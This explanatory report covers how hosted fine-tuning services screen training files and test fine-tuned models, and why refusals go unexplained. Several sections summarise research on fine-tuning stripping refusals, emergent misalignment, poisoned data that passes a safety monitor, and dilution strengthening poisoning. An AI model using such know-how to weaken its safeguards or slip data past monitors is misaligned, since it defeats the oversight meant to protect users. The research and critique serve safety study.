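# How AI providers screen fine-tuning data, and why rejections go unexplained

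## Hosted fine-tuning and why providers check the data

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a customer's own examples to change its behaviour. Several large companies sell this as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains a version of its model on them, and the customer uses that version over the internet. The company checks the data, and in some cases the finished model too, against its rules on acceptable use and refuses whatever fails.

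When a provider rejects a dataset, it often doesn't say which example caused the rejection. A business that wants a chatbot to write in its house style will seldom have this problem. People who study hate speech, violence, illness or the misbehaviour of AI systems are more likely to, because their data contain the kind of material the checks are meant to catch.

### From training example to finished model

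A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A prompt instructs the model for a single request without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, or adds a small set of new ones, so that the model behaves in the desired way without needing fresh instructions each time. Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompts, and to move on to tuning if prompts fall short and they have roughly 100 or more labelled examples. Tuning gives them more consistent output and shorter, cheaper prompts.

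Suppose a university group wants a model to grade abusive comments under local news stories. Each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. One might pair "Grade this comment from 0 to 3: *Nobody wants your family in this town, go home*" with "2: hostile to a group, no explicit threat". The group's training file contains several hundred such examples, one per line. The file wouldn't teach a model to abuse anyone, but much of its text is abusive, so an automatic check that doesn't account for the text's purpose may flag it. Marking harmless material as a violation in this way is called a false positive.

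Training files can be short. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives the same two figures but describes hundreds or thousands of examples as best practice, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. After an unexplained refusal, a researcher can reread 50 entries in an afternoon, but rereading 5,000 would take far longer.

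A hosted fine-tuning job starts when the customer picks a base model and uploads a training file. Microsoft's service immediately checks that the file has the right format and text encoding and is smaller than 512 MB, so it can reject a file for reasons unrelated to its content. A separate automatic check, the file screen, examines the content before training starts. The provider needs a threshold for this screen, either a score or a number of flagged examples, above which it refuses the file.

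If the file passes, training begins. The model goes through the examples, usually several times, and each pass shifts the weights a little towards the answers in the file. Microsoft says training takes minutes to hours, depending on the model and the amount of data. After each full pass, the service saves a working copy of the model, called a checkpoint. OpenAI keeps the last three in case the later passes made the model worse.

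The provider may then run a post-training check, testing the fine-tuned model's behaviour before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests for 13 categories of harm and blocks the model if too many examples in any one category fail. Microsoft also runs safety evaluations before it makes a checkpoint from a paused job available. A customer whose file or model fails receives a rejection notice. If the model passes, the customer gets an identifier for it and can send it prompts like any other model from that provider.

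In hosted fine-tuning, the model's weights stay on the provider's machines throughout, so the provider can refuse to train on a file. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on their own machines without a provider screening the data.

OpenAI's guide covers the post-training check in some detail, with a description of every category. It contains no account of the file screen.

### Why rules on use reach the training data

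A usage policy is a provider's published set of rules on what customers may do with its models. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. An earlier version, *Usage policies* (2025), gives an idea of what such rules usually cover. It forbade customers to use OpenAI's services for harassment, terrorism, weapons development and the promotion of self-harm or disordered eating, among other things.

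These are all uses, but a training file consists of text, and the provider has to infer the use from it. Someone who wants to write threats and a team that wants to detect them might both upload files full of threats, with nearly identical prompts. This ambiguity causes much of the trouble that researchers have with file screens.

The argument for checking training data as well as prompts is that harmful training data changes the model itself, including its learned refusals, and every later answer comes from the changed model. A harmful prompt that gets past those refusals produces one bad answer. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it gave a similar reason for screening training files: "to preserve the default model's safety features".

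In 2023, OpenAI screened training files with its Moderation API and a second system that ran on GPT-4. The Moderation API is a free public service that scores text for harmful content, and customers can run their own examples through it before they upload a file. A clean score doesn't guarantee that the file will pass, because the API was only one part of the 2023 screen and may not be the system that screens training files today.

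### What fine-tuning does to a model's refusals

OpenAI's stated reason assumes that fine-tuning can damage safety features, and there is good evidence that it can. In 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat, then tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the researchers' policy brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that a very small amount of explicitly harmful data, at trivial cost, was enough to make both models comply with most such requests. The models also complied with harmful requests on subjects that the training data didn't cover. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed a general safeguard rather than taught the models anything new.

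The team also fine-tuned the models on popular, harmless datasets that machine-learning researchers use to improve a model's general abilities. Refusals weakened again, though less than before. A customer with no bad intentions could therefore end up with a less safe model without knowing it.

The weakness seen in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 has persisted in newer models. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests to which the model gives an unsafe answer, as judged by a second AI model. The rate is close to zero for a model straight from safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a study of why the effect occurs, describes a sharp rise as the typical outcome of fine-tuning on harmless data, and cites experiments in which the rate reached its maximum after as few as 100 examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts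 Evaluation Consistency* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a review of earlier work.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on clearly harmless data can make a model less safe. Two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, lost a substantial part of their safety after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems, though they lost less than after training on harmful data. The paper also proposes a training method that protects the internal structure on which refusals depend. With this method, the models kept much more of their safety and did about as well at the mathematics. The damage therefore seems to come from how people commonly fine-tune, and to be at least partly avoidable.

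Results from medicine are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that fine-tuning on medical material had made three models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, less safe. It had made UltraMedical consistently safer, and its effect on Google's MedGemma depended on the size of the model. Fine-tuning therefore has a strong tendency to weaken refusals, but there are exceptions. These may well reflect deliberate effort by the developers, which is the paper's interpretation of the UltraMedical result.

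The newer experiments are indirect evidence about what happens to a commercial model such as GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash when it is fine-tuned on its provider's machines, where the provider may take extra precautions. *RefusalGuard* used small, open-weight models, and no one checked them between training and testing. The 2023 experiments did include a commercial model on its provider's public service, but they are three years old.

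Harmful data do the most damage, which is a fair argument for screening files. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless data can also weaken a model. A screen for harmful content will miss such data, and only a test of the finished model can detect the damage. A customer whose file contains nothing harmful may therefore still have the model blocked at the end. This also means that the contents of a file are a rather poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model will be, which is an argument against refusing a research dataset for its vocabulary alone.

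### Who offers hosted fine-tuning in December 2026

The three big cloud companies all sell hosted fine-tuning. Google made the most recent addition on 20 November 2026, when supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the desired answers, as in the example above. Google also tunes open-weight models for customers on its own machines, including its Gemma 4 family, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

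Microsoft's service, Foundry, is the other main way to access OpenAI's models. In May 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and the reasoning model o4-mini as available for fine-tuning, with GPT-5 in a private trial. The list also included four open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Amazon offers fine-tuning through Bedrock. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova and Titan models, several versions of Meta's Llama 3, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024.

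OpenAI itself is leaving the business. OpenAI has published this timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, and fine-tuned versions go with them |

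Existing fine-tuned models keep working until their base model shuts down. A version of GPT-4.1 that a customer trains in the first days of January will therefore work for little more than a week, unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team. The company says this is possible in some cases. OpenAI does not explain the withdrawal in its timetable. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer who had received the announcement by email guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

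Some fine-tuning of OpenAI's models will continue after OpenAI's own fine-tuning service ends. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) told current customers that they could keep training the two models on Foundry.

OpenAI will stop accepting fine-tuning jobs in a month, but its practice is still the one to study, mainly because it is the best documented. OpenAI has named the categories in its post-training check and explained what the owner of a failed model can see. Most of the rejections on public record are also OpenAI's, since its customers have complained on an open forum. The public evidence is therefore skewed toward OpenAI, and what holds there may not hold for Google or Amazon. The forum does occasionally include information that official documentation lacks. In the thread *Image fine tuning,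 false positive content policy violation*, a participant who appears to work at OpenAI replied to customers whose image datasets had run into the screen. "I wish we had better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not," this person wrote, and was openly unsure how much more they were allowed to say.

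## How a training file is screened before training

The file screen has to reduce hundreds or thousands of examples to a single decision. A classifier or a language model first scores each example for several kinds of harm. Examples that score above a threshold are flagged, and a rule determines from the flags whether the file passes. Each provider makes its own choices at every step, so the same file can pass at one company and fail at another. Providers publish few of these choices.

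### From scores to flags

A classifier is a model trained to sort material into fixed categories. The best documented one in this field is OpenAI's moderation endpoint (the Moderation API). OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. For each text, the endpoint returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for every category, plus one overall flag.

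A classifier might score the comment from the university group's file, "Nobody wants your family in this town, go home", at 0.6 for harassment, 0.4 for hate and 0.1 for violence. A threshold of 0.5 would flag it for harassment only, a threshold of 0.3 would flag it for both harassment and hate, and a threshold of 0.7 would not flag it at all. A provider can therefore make its screen much stricter by lowering the threshold, without changing the classifier. Customers would notice only that files they had trained on before now fail.

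A language model can do the scoring instead. The provider gives it the policy and a training example, and asks whether the example breaks the policy. The model can use an instruction such as "Grade this comment from 0 to 3" to recognize that the example is meant for detecting abuse. A classifier trained mainly on single messages is more likely to flag the example because of an insult in the comment. However, running a large model over the whole file can be expensive, and the model may answer the same question differently on another day.

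The result also depends on which part of an example the provider submits for scoring. In the group's file, the prompts contain abuse, but the answers are labels such as "2: hostile to a group, no explicit threat". A check of the answers alone would pass nearly everything, while one that included the prompts might flag half the file.

### From flags to a verdict

The strictest rule is to reject a file for a single flag. A provider can instead allow a fixed number of flags or a fixed share of the file. A limit of 10 flags allows 2% of a 500-example file to be flagged, but only 0.2% of a 5,000-example file. A limit of 1% treats both files alike but allows 50 flagged examples in the larger one. Since even a little harmful data can undo a model's refusals, providers have a reason to keep the limit low, although a lower limit wrongly rejects more harmless files.

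The provider also has to decide whether to drop the flagged examples or refuse the whole file. If it drops them, the customer gets a model that isn't quite the one they asked for. Without the most abusive comments, for example, the university group's grader would be trained on almost no examples of a "3". Refusing the file avoids this distortion but leaves the customer without a model, even if only a dozen lines in a thousand were flagged.

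A provider can judge each example separately or judge the file as a whole. Some examples are harmful only in combination, and a check that looks at one line at a time will miss that harm. Judging the whole file could also help researchers, because the purpose of a dataset is much clearer from 500 graded comments than from one. But a refusal based on the whole file is harder to explain, because there may be no single example to point to.

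### What OpenAI and Microsoft have disclosed

OpenAI's 2023 screen used both kinds of scorer, a classifier and a language model, but OpenAI didn't give any thresholds or explain how it combined the two results. The way they are combined greatly affects how many harmless examples get flagged. Suppose each system wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless examples, and their mistakes are unrelated. The screen would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless examples if a flag from either system is enough, but only one in 40,000 if both have to agree.

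OpenAI's standard refusal message, which a customer quoted in the forum thread *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, gives two possible grounds for rejecting a file: it "contains too many examples that violate" the usage policies, or it "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some flagged examples, though the message gives no number. The second ground concerns what the model would learn to write, so OpenAI may pay particular attention to the answers, or may judge the file as a whole.

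The screen seems to be stricter for newer models, or to have become stricter over time. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but refused it for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions. Verdicts may also vary between runs. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer launched two jobs at the same time with the same data except for a label attached to the instructions. One job finished and OpenAI refused the other. A language model acting as judge could cause this variation, but so could a software fault, which was the customer's guess.

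Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check of the data for four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the check finds content above a set severity level, the job fails, and Microsoft names the categories and doesn't charge the customer. Microsoft runs the check in a private workspace for each customer and doesn't store the training data as part of the check.

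Microsoft uses four severity levels for harmful content in general: safe, low, medium and high. Its page on fine-tuning doesn't specify which level is the limit for training data. Customers can't change this limit, which is separate from any content filter they have set up for a finished model.

That separation caused trouble for Ayala (2025), who posted the question *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* on Microsoft's support forum. Ayala's organisation had Microsoft's approval to change its content filters and was building a classifier that needed the flagged examples, but the job failed with the message "violence (70)". The 70 is presumably the number of flagged lines, which suggests that Microsoft's screen counts flags, but the number at which it refuses a file is unknown. The rejected file was the validation file, the examples a customer holds back from training to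 measure progress, so the screen covers that file too.

### How providers screen images

OpenAI added images to its fine-tuning service in October 2024. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* excludes images that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from programs), even when the images are harmless. These rules don't exclude a photograph of a weapon, though it may still violate the usage policies. The rules are hard to reconcile with some of the uses that OpenAI advertised. OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) mentioned better object detection for self-driving cars, and photographs of streets often include people.

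In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a customer wanted to label cartoon characters made with AI. The participant who appears to work at OpenAI replied that cartoon figures count as people, because a model trained on them could also be used for harm. This person added that OpenAI makes exceptions only for customers who have a high enough "trust tier" and whose plans it has reviewed.

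OpenAI skips individual offending pictures and trains on the rest. The same participant explained in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* that the company had considered blurring them instead, but decided against it because blurred pictures would more often make a model perform badly for reasons the customer couldn't see.

There is also a limit for the whole file. In *Vision Finetuning failure*, a customer reported that a job using Pokémon pictures had failed because "too many images were skipped due to moderation". The participant from OpenAI also mentioned outright violations that block the entire file. For images, then, OpenAI appears to drop individual pictures, refuse the file if it has dropped too many, and refuse it at once for the worst material.

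Technical faults make the results hard to interpret, because OpenAI also skips an image if it is too large, has the wrong format or sits at a web address that the service can't reach. *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning* describes a customer's loss of 1,730 of 9,443 examples, or 18%. One message covered all of them and listed children, faces, people, an inaccessible address and an invalid format as reasons. The customer was almost certain that most of the pictures showed plants. The screen may have mistaken leaves for faces, or it may have failed to download the files.

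A user in the thread on false positives explained that if a training file contains links to pictures, the service fetches each one during the check, so a slow server or a firewall can cause the customer to lose an example. Another customer, who had photographs of industrial settings, put the image data directly into the file to rule this out, but the screen still rejected the pictures. This customer later found human faces in some of them. The same person seems to have complained of a false positive rate of almost 80%, but many of those rejections may have been correct under the rule on faces.

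Microsoft's service also skips images that contain people, faces or CAPTCHAs. *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (Lin, 2025) describes training files that had passed a month earlier but now failed, with most images marked as CAPTCHAs. A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that OpenAI had probably tightened its detection. If so, a change at OpenAI can cause refusals at Microsoft, and the customer and the forum's staff may not know about it beforehand.

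### Google, Amazon and a smaller service

Google drops individual examples too, but the reasons it documents are technical. Google Cloud's *SupervisedTuningDataStats* reference page describes the statistics that the service returns for a tuning job, including the number of dropped examples, the positions of some of them in the file, and the reason each of those was dropped. The reasons it lists are too many tokens (the word fragments that models process), an invalid image, and too many images, but the list ends in "etc.", so there may be others. A customer who loses an example because of its length can therefore sometimes find it in the file. Customers of other providers would like to be able to do the same for examples dropped because of their content.

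Google Cloud does not mention content screening in its overview of tuning. Its description of abuse monitoring covers customers' prompts and, for certain models, the responses, but not tuning datasets. Google may still screen tuning datasets, since these omissions are weak evidence either way.

In Amazon's documentation, the check depends on which company made the model. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for fine-tuning jobs that "automated tests" have flagged as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. The message tells the customer to contact support but doesn't identify the category of problem or the line in the training file. The page has no equivalent message for Amazon's own models or for Meta's. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* contains only a general statement that the service may use automated means to detect violations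 of its own terms or those of other model makers.

Thinking Machines is a smaller company whose service, Tinker, fine-tunes open-weight models for customers. Its *Service Terms of Use* give it the right, but not the obligation, to monitor customers' content by automated or manual review, which would allow it to screen training files.

| Provider | Documented content check before training | What follows | What remains undocumented |
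|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text | Moderation API and a GPT-4-based system, as of 2023 | OpenAI refuses the file if it finds too many violations | Thresholds, number of flags allowed, changes since 2023 |
| OpenAI, images | Scan for people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs | OpenAI skips the image, and refuses the file if it skips too many | Number of skipped images allowed |
| Microsoft | Violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, self-harm | The job fails | Severity limit for training data, number of flags allowed |
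| AWS | Automated tests against Anthropic's terms | AWS refers the customer to support | Categories, thresholds, checks for other makers' models |
| Google Cloud | None | Google drops examples for technical reasons | Whether Google screens content at all |
| Thinking Machines | None, but the company may review customers' content | Nothing specific to training files | Whether and how the company uses this right |

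### How accurate the moderation endpoint is

OpenAI's endpoint is the only scorer in this group with published accuracy figures for each category, given as the area under the precision-recall curve.

Suppose a set of 1,000 comments contains 50 real threats. At a certain threshold, a classifier flags 60 comments, and 40 of these are real threats. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are real threats, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of real threats that it catches, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. With a lower threshold, the classifier would catch more of the ten threats it missed, but it would usually flag more harmless comments too. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is a number between 0 and 1. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores about the share of real threats in the data, which is 0.05 here.

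OpenAI reports these results for text:

| Category | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Harassment, threatening | 0.637 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.673 |
| Hate, threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit acts, violent | 0.725 |
| Illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Violence, graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.826 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
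| Violence | 0.875 |
| Sexual content | 0.950 |

The endpoint is very good at recognising sexual content but much weaker on threats, where any threshold will either miss many real ones or flag many harmless messages. Part of the difference may come from the test data, since a rare category is harder to score well on. The weakness is still a problem for people who study threats or self-harm, because the classifier is least reliable on some of the material central to their work.

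The figures come from tests OpenAI ran on public datasets when it released the model in September 2024, so they don't cover newer data. They also don't give a false positive rate. In the example above, the classifier wrongly flagged 20 of the 950 harmless comments, or 2.1%, but a different threshold would change that rate without changing the curve.

### Clean scores and refused files

OpenAI's support staff have advised customers to check their data with the moderation endpoint before uploading it, according to a reply that one customer posted in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. Many customers have done this and still had their files refused. One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the endpoint flagged, and received the same refusal as before. Another customer's file failed even though every example scored 0.12 or lower in every category. *Public Moderation API Passed, But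 Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a 2025 case in which a customer ran every line through the endpoint, which flagged almost nothing, and OpenAI still refused the file.

Heavier cuts have produced mixed results. In the thread about the endpoint being insufficient, one customer got a file accepted after removing every example flagged in any category. Another did the same, keeping only 6% of the data, and still failed. A participant in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, removing everything that scored above 0.001 and then a few lines that mentioned politics.

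One customer also reported that OpenAI had accepted some examples that the endpoint flagged, so the endpoint is not simply a more lenient version of the file screen.

These forum posts don't show how often OpenAI wrongly refuses files. People whose files pass have little reason to post, and outsiders can't inspect the data of those who do post, some of whom may well have uploaded material that OpenAI has good reason to refuse. But the threads contain more than a few credible cases in which OpenAI refused a file after the endpoint returned a clean result, which is enough to show that a clean result doesn't guarantee acceptance.

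The second, GPT-4-based system is one likely explanation. OpenAI may also use lower thresholds for training files than for the endpoint's public flags, or submit the text differently from its customers. Some customers send each message to the endpoint separately and others join a whole example into one text, and the same words can score differently in the two forms. If OpenAI judges the file as a whole, checking single lines would not reveal the problem.

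The file screen and the moderation endpoint may also look for different things. None of the endpoint's 13 categories covers politics, yet several customers had trouble with political data. OpenAI's test of finished models has a category for propaganda, and if the file screen has a similar one, the endpoint can't predict what it will flag. The difference is clearer for images, which are screened for faces, people, children and CAPTCHAs. A customer in *We've added support for vision fine-tuning* noticed that the endpoint has no categories for these. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide presents the endpoint as serving a different purpose, helping developers enforce the policies of their own applications.

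OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also a poor guide to another company's screen. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes using it to clean a dataset that included film and television dialogue after Microsoft's service had refused the data for violence. The endpoint removed some conversations, but Microsoft refused the rest for the same reason.

### How small error rates sink whole files

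A screen can be right about almost every example and still refuse most harmless files. Suppose a file contains 1,000 harmless examples and the screen wrongly flags each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. If a single flag is enough to refuse the file, the chance of a wrongful refusal is

1 − (1 − *p*)^1000.

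Suppose a screen refuses a file if it flags any example, and its errors are independent. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per example, it would refuse about 63% of harmless files containing 1,000 examples. With a rate of 0.5%, it would refuse about 99.3%.

Tolerating some flags in each file can greatly reduce wrongful refusals. At the same 0.5% rate, the screen wrongly flags an average of five examples in a file of 1,000 harmless ones. If the provider refuses only files with more than 10 flags, it wrongly refuses about 1.3% of them. But a file of 5,000 harmless examples gets 25 false flags on average, and the provider would refuse 99.9% of such files under the same limit. A limit set as a share of the file, such as 1%, would let nearly all of them through.

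Dropping only the flagged examples is even more lenient. In the thread on false positives among images, one customer estimated that the screen had wrongly skipped about 100 of 22,000 pictures, or roughly 0.5%, and called it "not a big deal". If a single flag were enough to reject the whole file, the same error rate would have left that customer with no realistic chance of training a model.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, but in real files they aren't. The examples in a training file usually share a subject and a vocabulary, so if a classifier has learned to associate certain words with abuse, it will make the same mistake on every example that contains them. OpenAI acknowledges in its information for developers that its models may react to the mention of a demographic group, so that a sentence such as "[subject] is selfish" can get a different score depending on the subject.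 To reduce this bias, OpenAI trained an earlier version on 69,000 artificial examples, some about real groups and some about random objects such as a black blanket. That version's score for hateful content, on the measure used in the table above, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The company claims only to have reduced the bias "to some degree".

Repeated text has a similar effect. Many training files begin every example with the same instruction. If the university group's instruction mentions threats and hostility, and those words raise the score slightly, they raise it in every example.

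Suppose 90% of examples across all customers deal with everyday subjects, and the screen wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The other 10% deal with hate, violence or self-harm, and the screen wrongly flags 4.1% of those. The overall false positive rate is again 0.5%. If each file has 1,000 harmless examples and the limit is 10 flags, a file about everyday subjects will get one false flag on average and almost never fail, while a file made up entirely of sensitive examples will average 41 and almost always fail.

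The true rates of wrongful refusal are unknown. The evidence that OpenAI's file screen wrongly refuses some kinds of data more often than others consists of the company's remarks about its public classifier and complaints from customers with political or offensive data. But any screen that responds to vocabulary is likely to concentrate some of its errors in certain kinds of files. A provider could test such a screen on a cross-section of its customers' files and find very few wrongful refusals, even if the screen rejected nearly every file from a laboratory that studies hate speech.

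## How the trained model is tested before release

Even if a customer's training file passes the screen, the provider can still block the model at the post-training check. This can be harder to fix than a rejected file, because the problem is the model's behaviour and the file may contain no offending line to delete.

### Why providers test the model as well as the file

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the subject of the data. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it under several other conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

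*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites later experiments in which even harmless or unrelated training data caused misalignment. The measured rate of misalignment depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, so the same file may misalign one model but not another. According to the paper, a test also has to distinguish misalignment from lost ability, since fine-tuning can make a model worse at answering.

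The file screen may not catch such effects. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned. An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the file. In experiments on small models, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same examples had little effect in one training set but caused misbehaviour in another.

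Some researchers are trying to connect a model's behaviour to particular training examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses an AI model to predict misalignment from the training data and to judge, for each row, whether training on many similar rows would contribute to it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) starts from a misaligned model's harmful answers and tests whether they push the model's weights in a similar direction to the insecure code it was trained on. The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe can only establish that something has gone wrong with a model. If either approach became reliable, a provider could also tell a customer which examples caused the problem.

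### OpenAI's 13 categories

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in these categories:

| Category | What OpenAI looks for |
|---|---|
| Advice | Advice or guidance that violates OpenAI's policies |
| Harassment, threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm |
| Hate | Hate based on race, religion, disability or another protected characteristic |
| Hate, threatening | Such hate combined with violence or serious harm |
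| Highly sensitive | "Highly sensitive data" that violates the policies |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting |
| Propaganda | Praise or help for an ideology that violates the policies |
| Self-harm, instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it |
| Self-harm, intent | Statements by a speaker who is harming themselves or intends to |
| Sensitive | "Sensitive data" that violates the policies |
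| Sexual content involving minors | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18 |
| Sexual content | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services, but not sex education |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or physical injury |

Only nine of these categories also exist in OpenAI's moderation endpoint, so customers can't use it to test for advice, propaganda or the two kinds of sensitive data. The definitions of those four aren't much help either, because each refers to OpenAI's policies without identifying the rule that applies. The definition of violence is too broad. Read literally, it covers a summary of a battle or a report of a car crash, and a model trained on history or news could hardly avoid producing such text.

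Each category has its own pass threshold. Suppose OpenAI asked 50 questions per category and allowed up to five harmful answers in each. A model with four harmful answers in each of the 13 categories would pass with 52 in total, while a model with six in one category and none elsewhere would fail. OpenAI publishes neither the thresholds nor the number of questions, so customers can't tell whether a blocked model missed a threshold by one answer or by 40.

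The questions are not public, but the test appears in error messages as refusals_v3, which suggests that OpenAI sends the model harmful requests and checks whether it refuses them. This could produce odd results for a specialised model. For example, the university group's comment grader might reply "3" when asked to write a threatening letter. That reply is harmless but isn't a refusal, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would score such an answer.

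When a model fails, OpenAI names the categories it failed in a message attached to the job. The customer can also retrieve the results for each category from the job's event log, under the type moderation_checks. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to add to the training data, and points customers to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. There is some evidence that extra training can help. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by training it further on 200 harmless examples.

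The obvious fix is to add examples in which the model refuses harmful requests, but those examples must contain the requests themselves. A participant in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* warned that the file screen may therefore reject the file, which would stop the customer from training on those examples.

The training method may also affect the result. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked*, a customer had trained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble. The customer then added a rejected answer to each example and used the new file for direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. The file passed the screen, but OpenAI blocked the model for its "tendency to produce outputs that violate" the usage policies. The added answers, the method or the test itself could explain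 the different outcome.

### Microsoft's simulated conversation

Microsoft tests a fine-tuned model by simulating a conversation with it, as it does with its base models. It checks the replies for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in training files: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If harmful content appears at more than "an acceptable rate", the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft doesn't publish that rate.

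None of these categories clearly covers propaganda or instructions for shoplifting, both of which OpenAI tests for, so a model that fails at one company might pass at the other. The difference will matter more once OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January.

Microsoft gives more detail about its general safety evaluations, which customers can run on their own applications. According to its *safety evaluations transparency note*, a specially fine-tuned version of GPT-4o attacks the application with adversarial prompts, and another GPT-4o model labels the results on a scale from very low to high risk. The check on fine-tuned models uses Microsoft's built-in safety metrics, so it probably works in a similar way. If so, whether a model passes depends on which prompts one AI model chooses and how another rates the responses.

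Microsoft logs only whether the model is deployable. This limits how much customer material it stores, but a customer who disputes a block a month later may find no record of the answers that caused it. The message to the customer lists the failed categories and recommends reviewing the training data, which doesn't help much if the data are harmless. Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run when it blocks a model, so the customer mainly loses time.

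### Wrong verdicts and broken tests

Forum complaints about OpenAI's check mix two kinds of failure. Sometimes the test finishes and the model has given too many harmful answers. At other times the test itself breaks down, and the customer can't use the model despite learning nothing about its safety.

In October 2025, OpenAI's safety test seems to have given a series of wrong results. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data analysis into step-by-step plans. The model failed the safety test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same settings, and the new model failed too. A reply said OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

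The reply implies that the fault was OpenAI's but doesn't identify it. Without the reply, chance would have been a reasonable explanation. A model with a 10% risk of a harmful answer to each question would, by chance, exceed a limit of five harmful answers in 50 in about 38% of tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that fine-tuning makes safety test results less consistent, which may add to the problem. A single run, whether passed or failed, is therefore weak evidence about a model near the limit.

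In the same month, other customers reported in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* that refusals_v3 had stopped with an error while testing for hate, illicit acts or sexual content. One was training on data unrelated to these subjects. The error message for hate means only that the test for hate didn't run properly, but it is easy to mistake for a finding of hate because it names the category. The forum reply was the same announcement of an update. A customer asked for release notes and got no further details, and a later post complained that jobs were still hanging and then failing.

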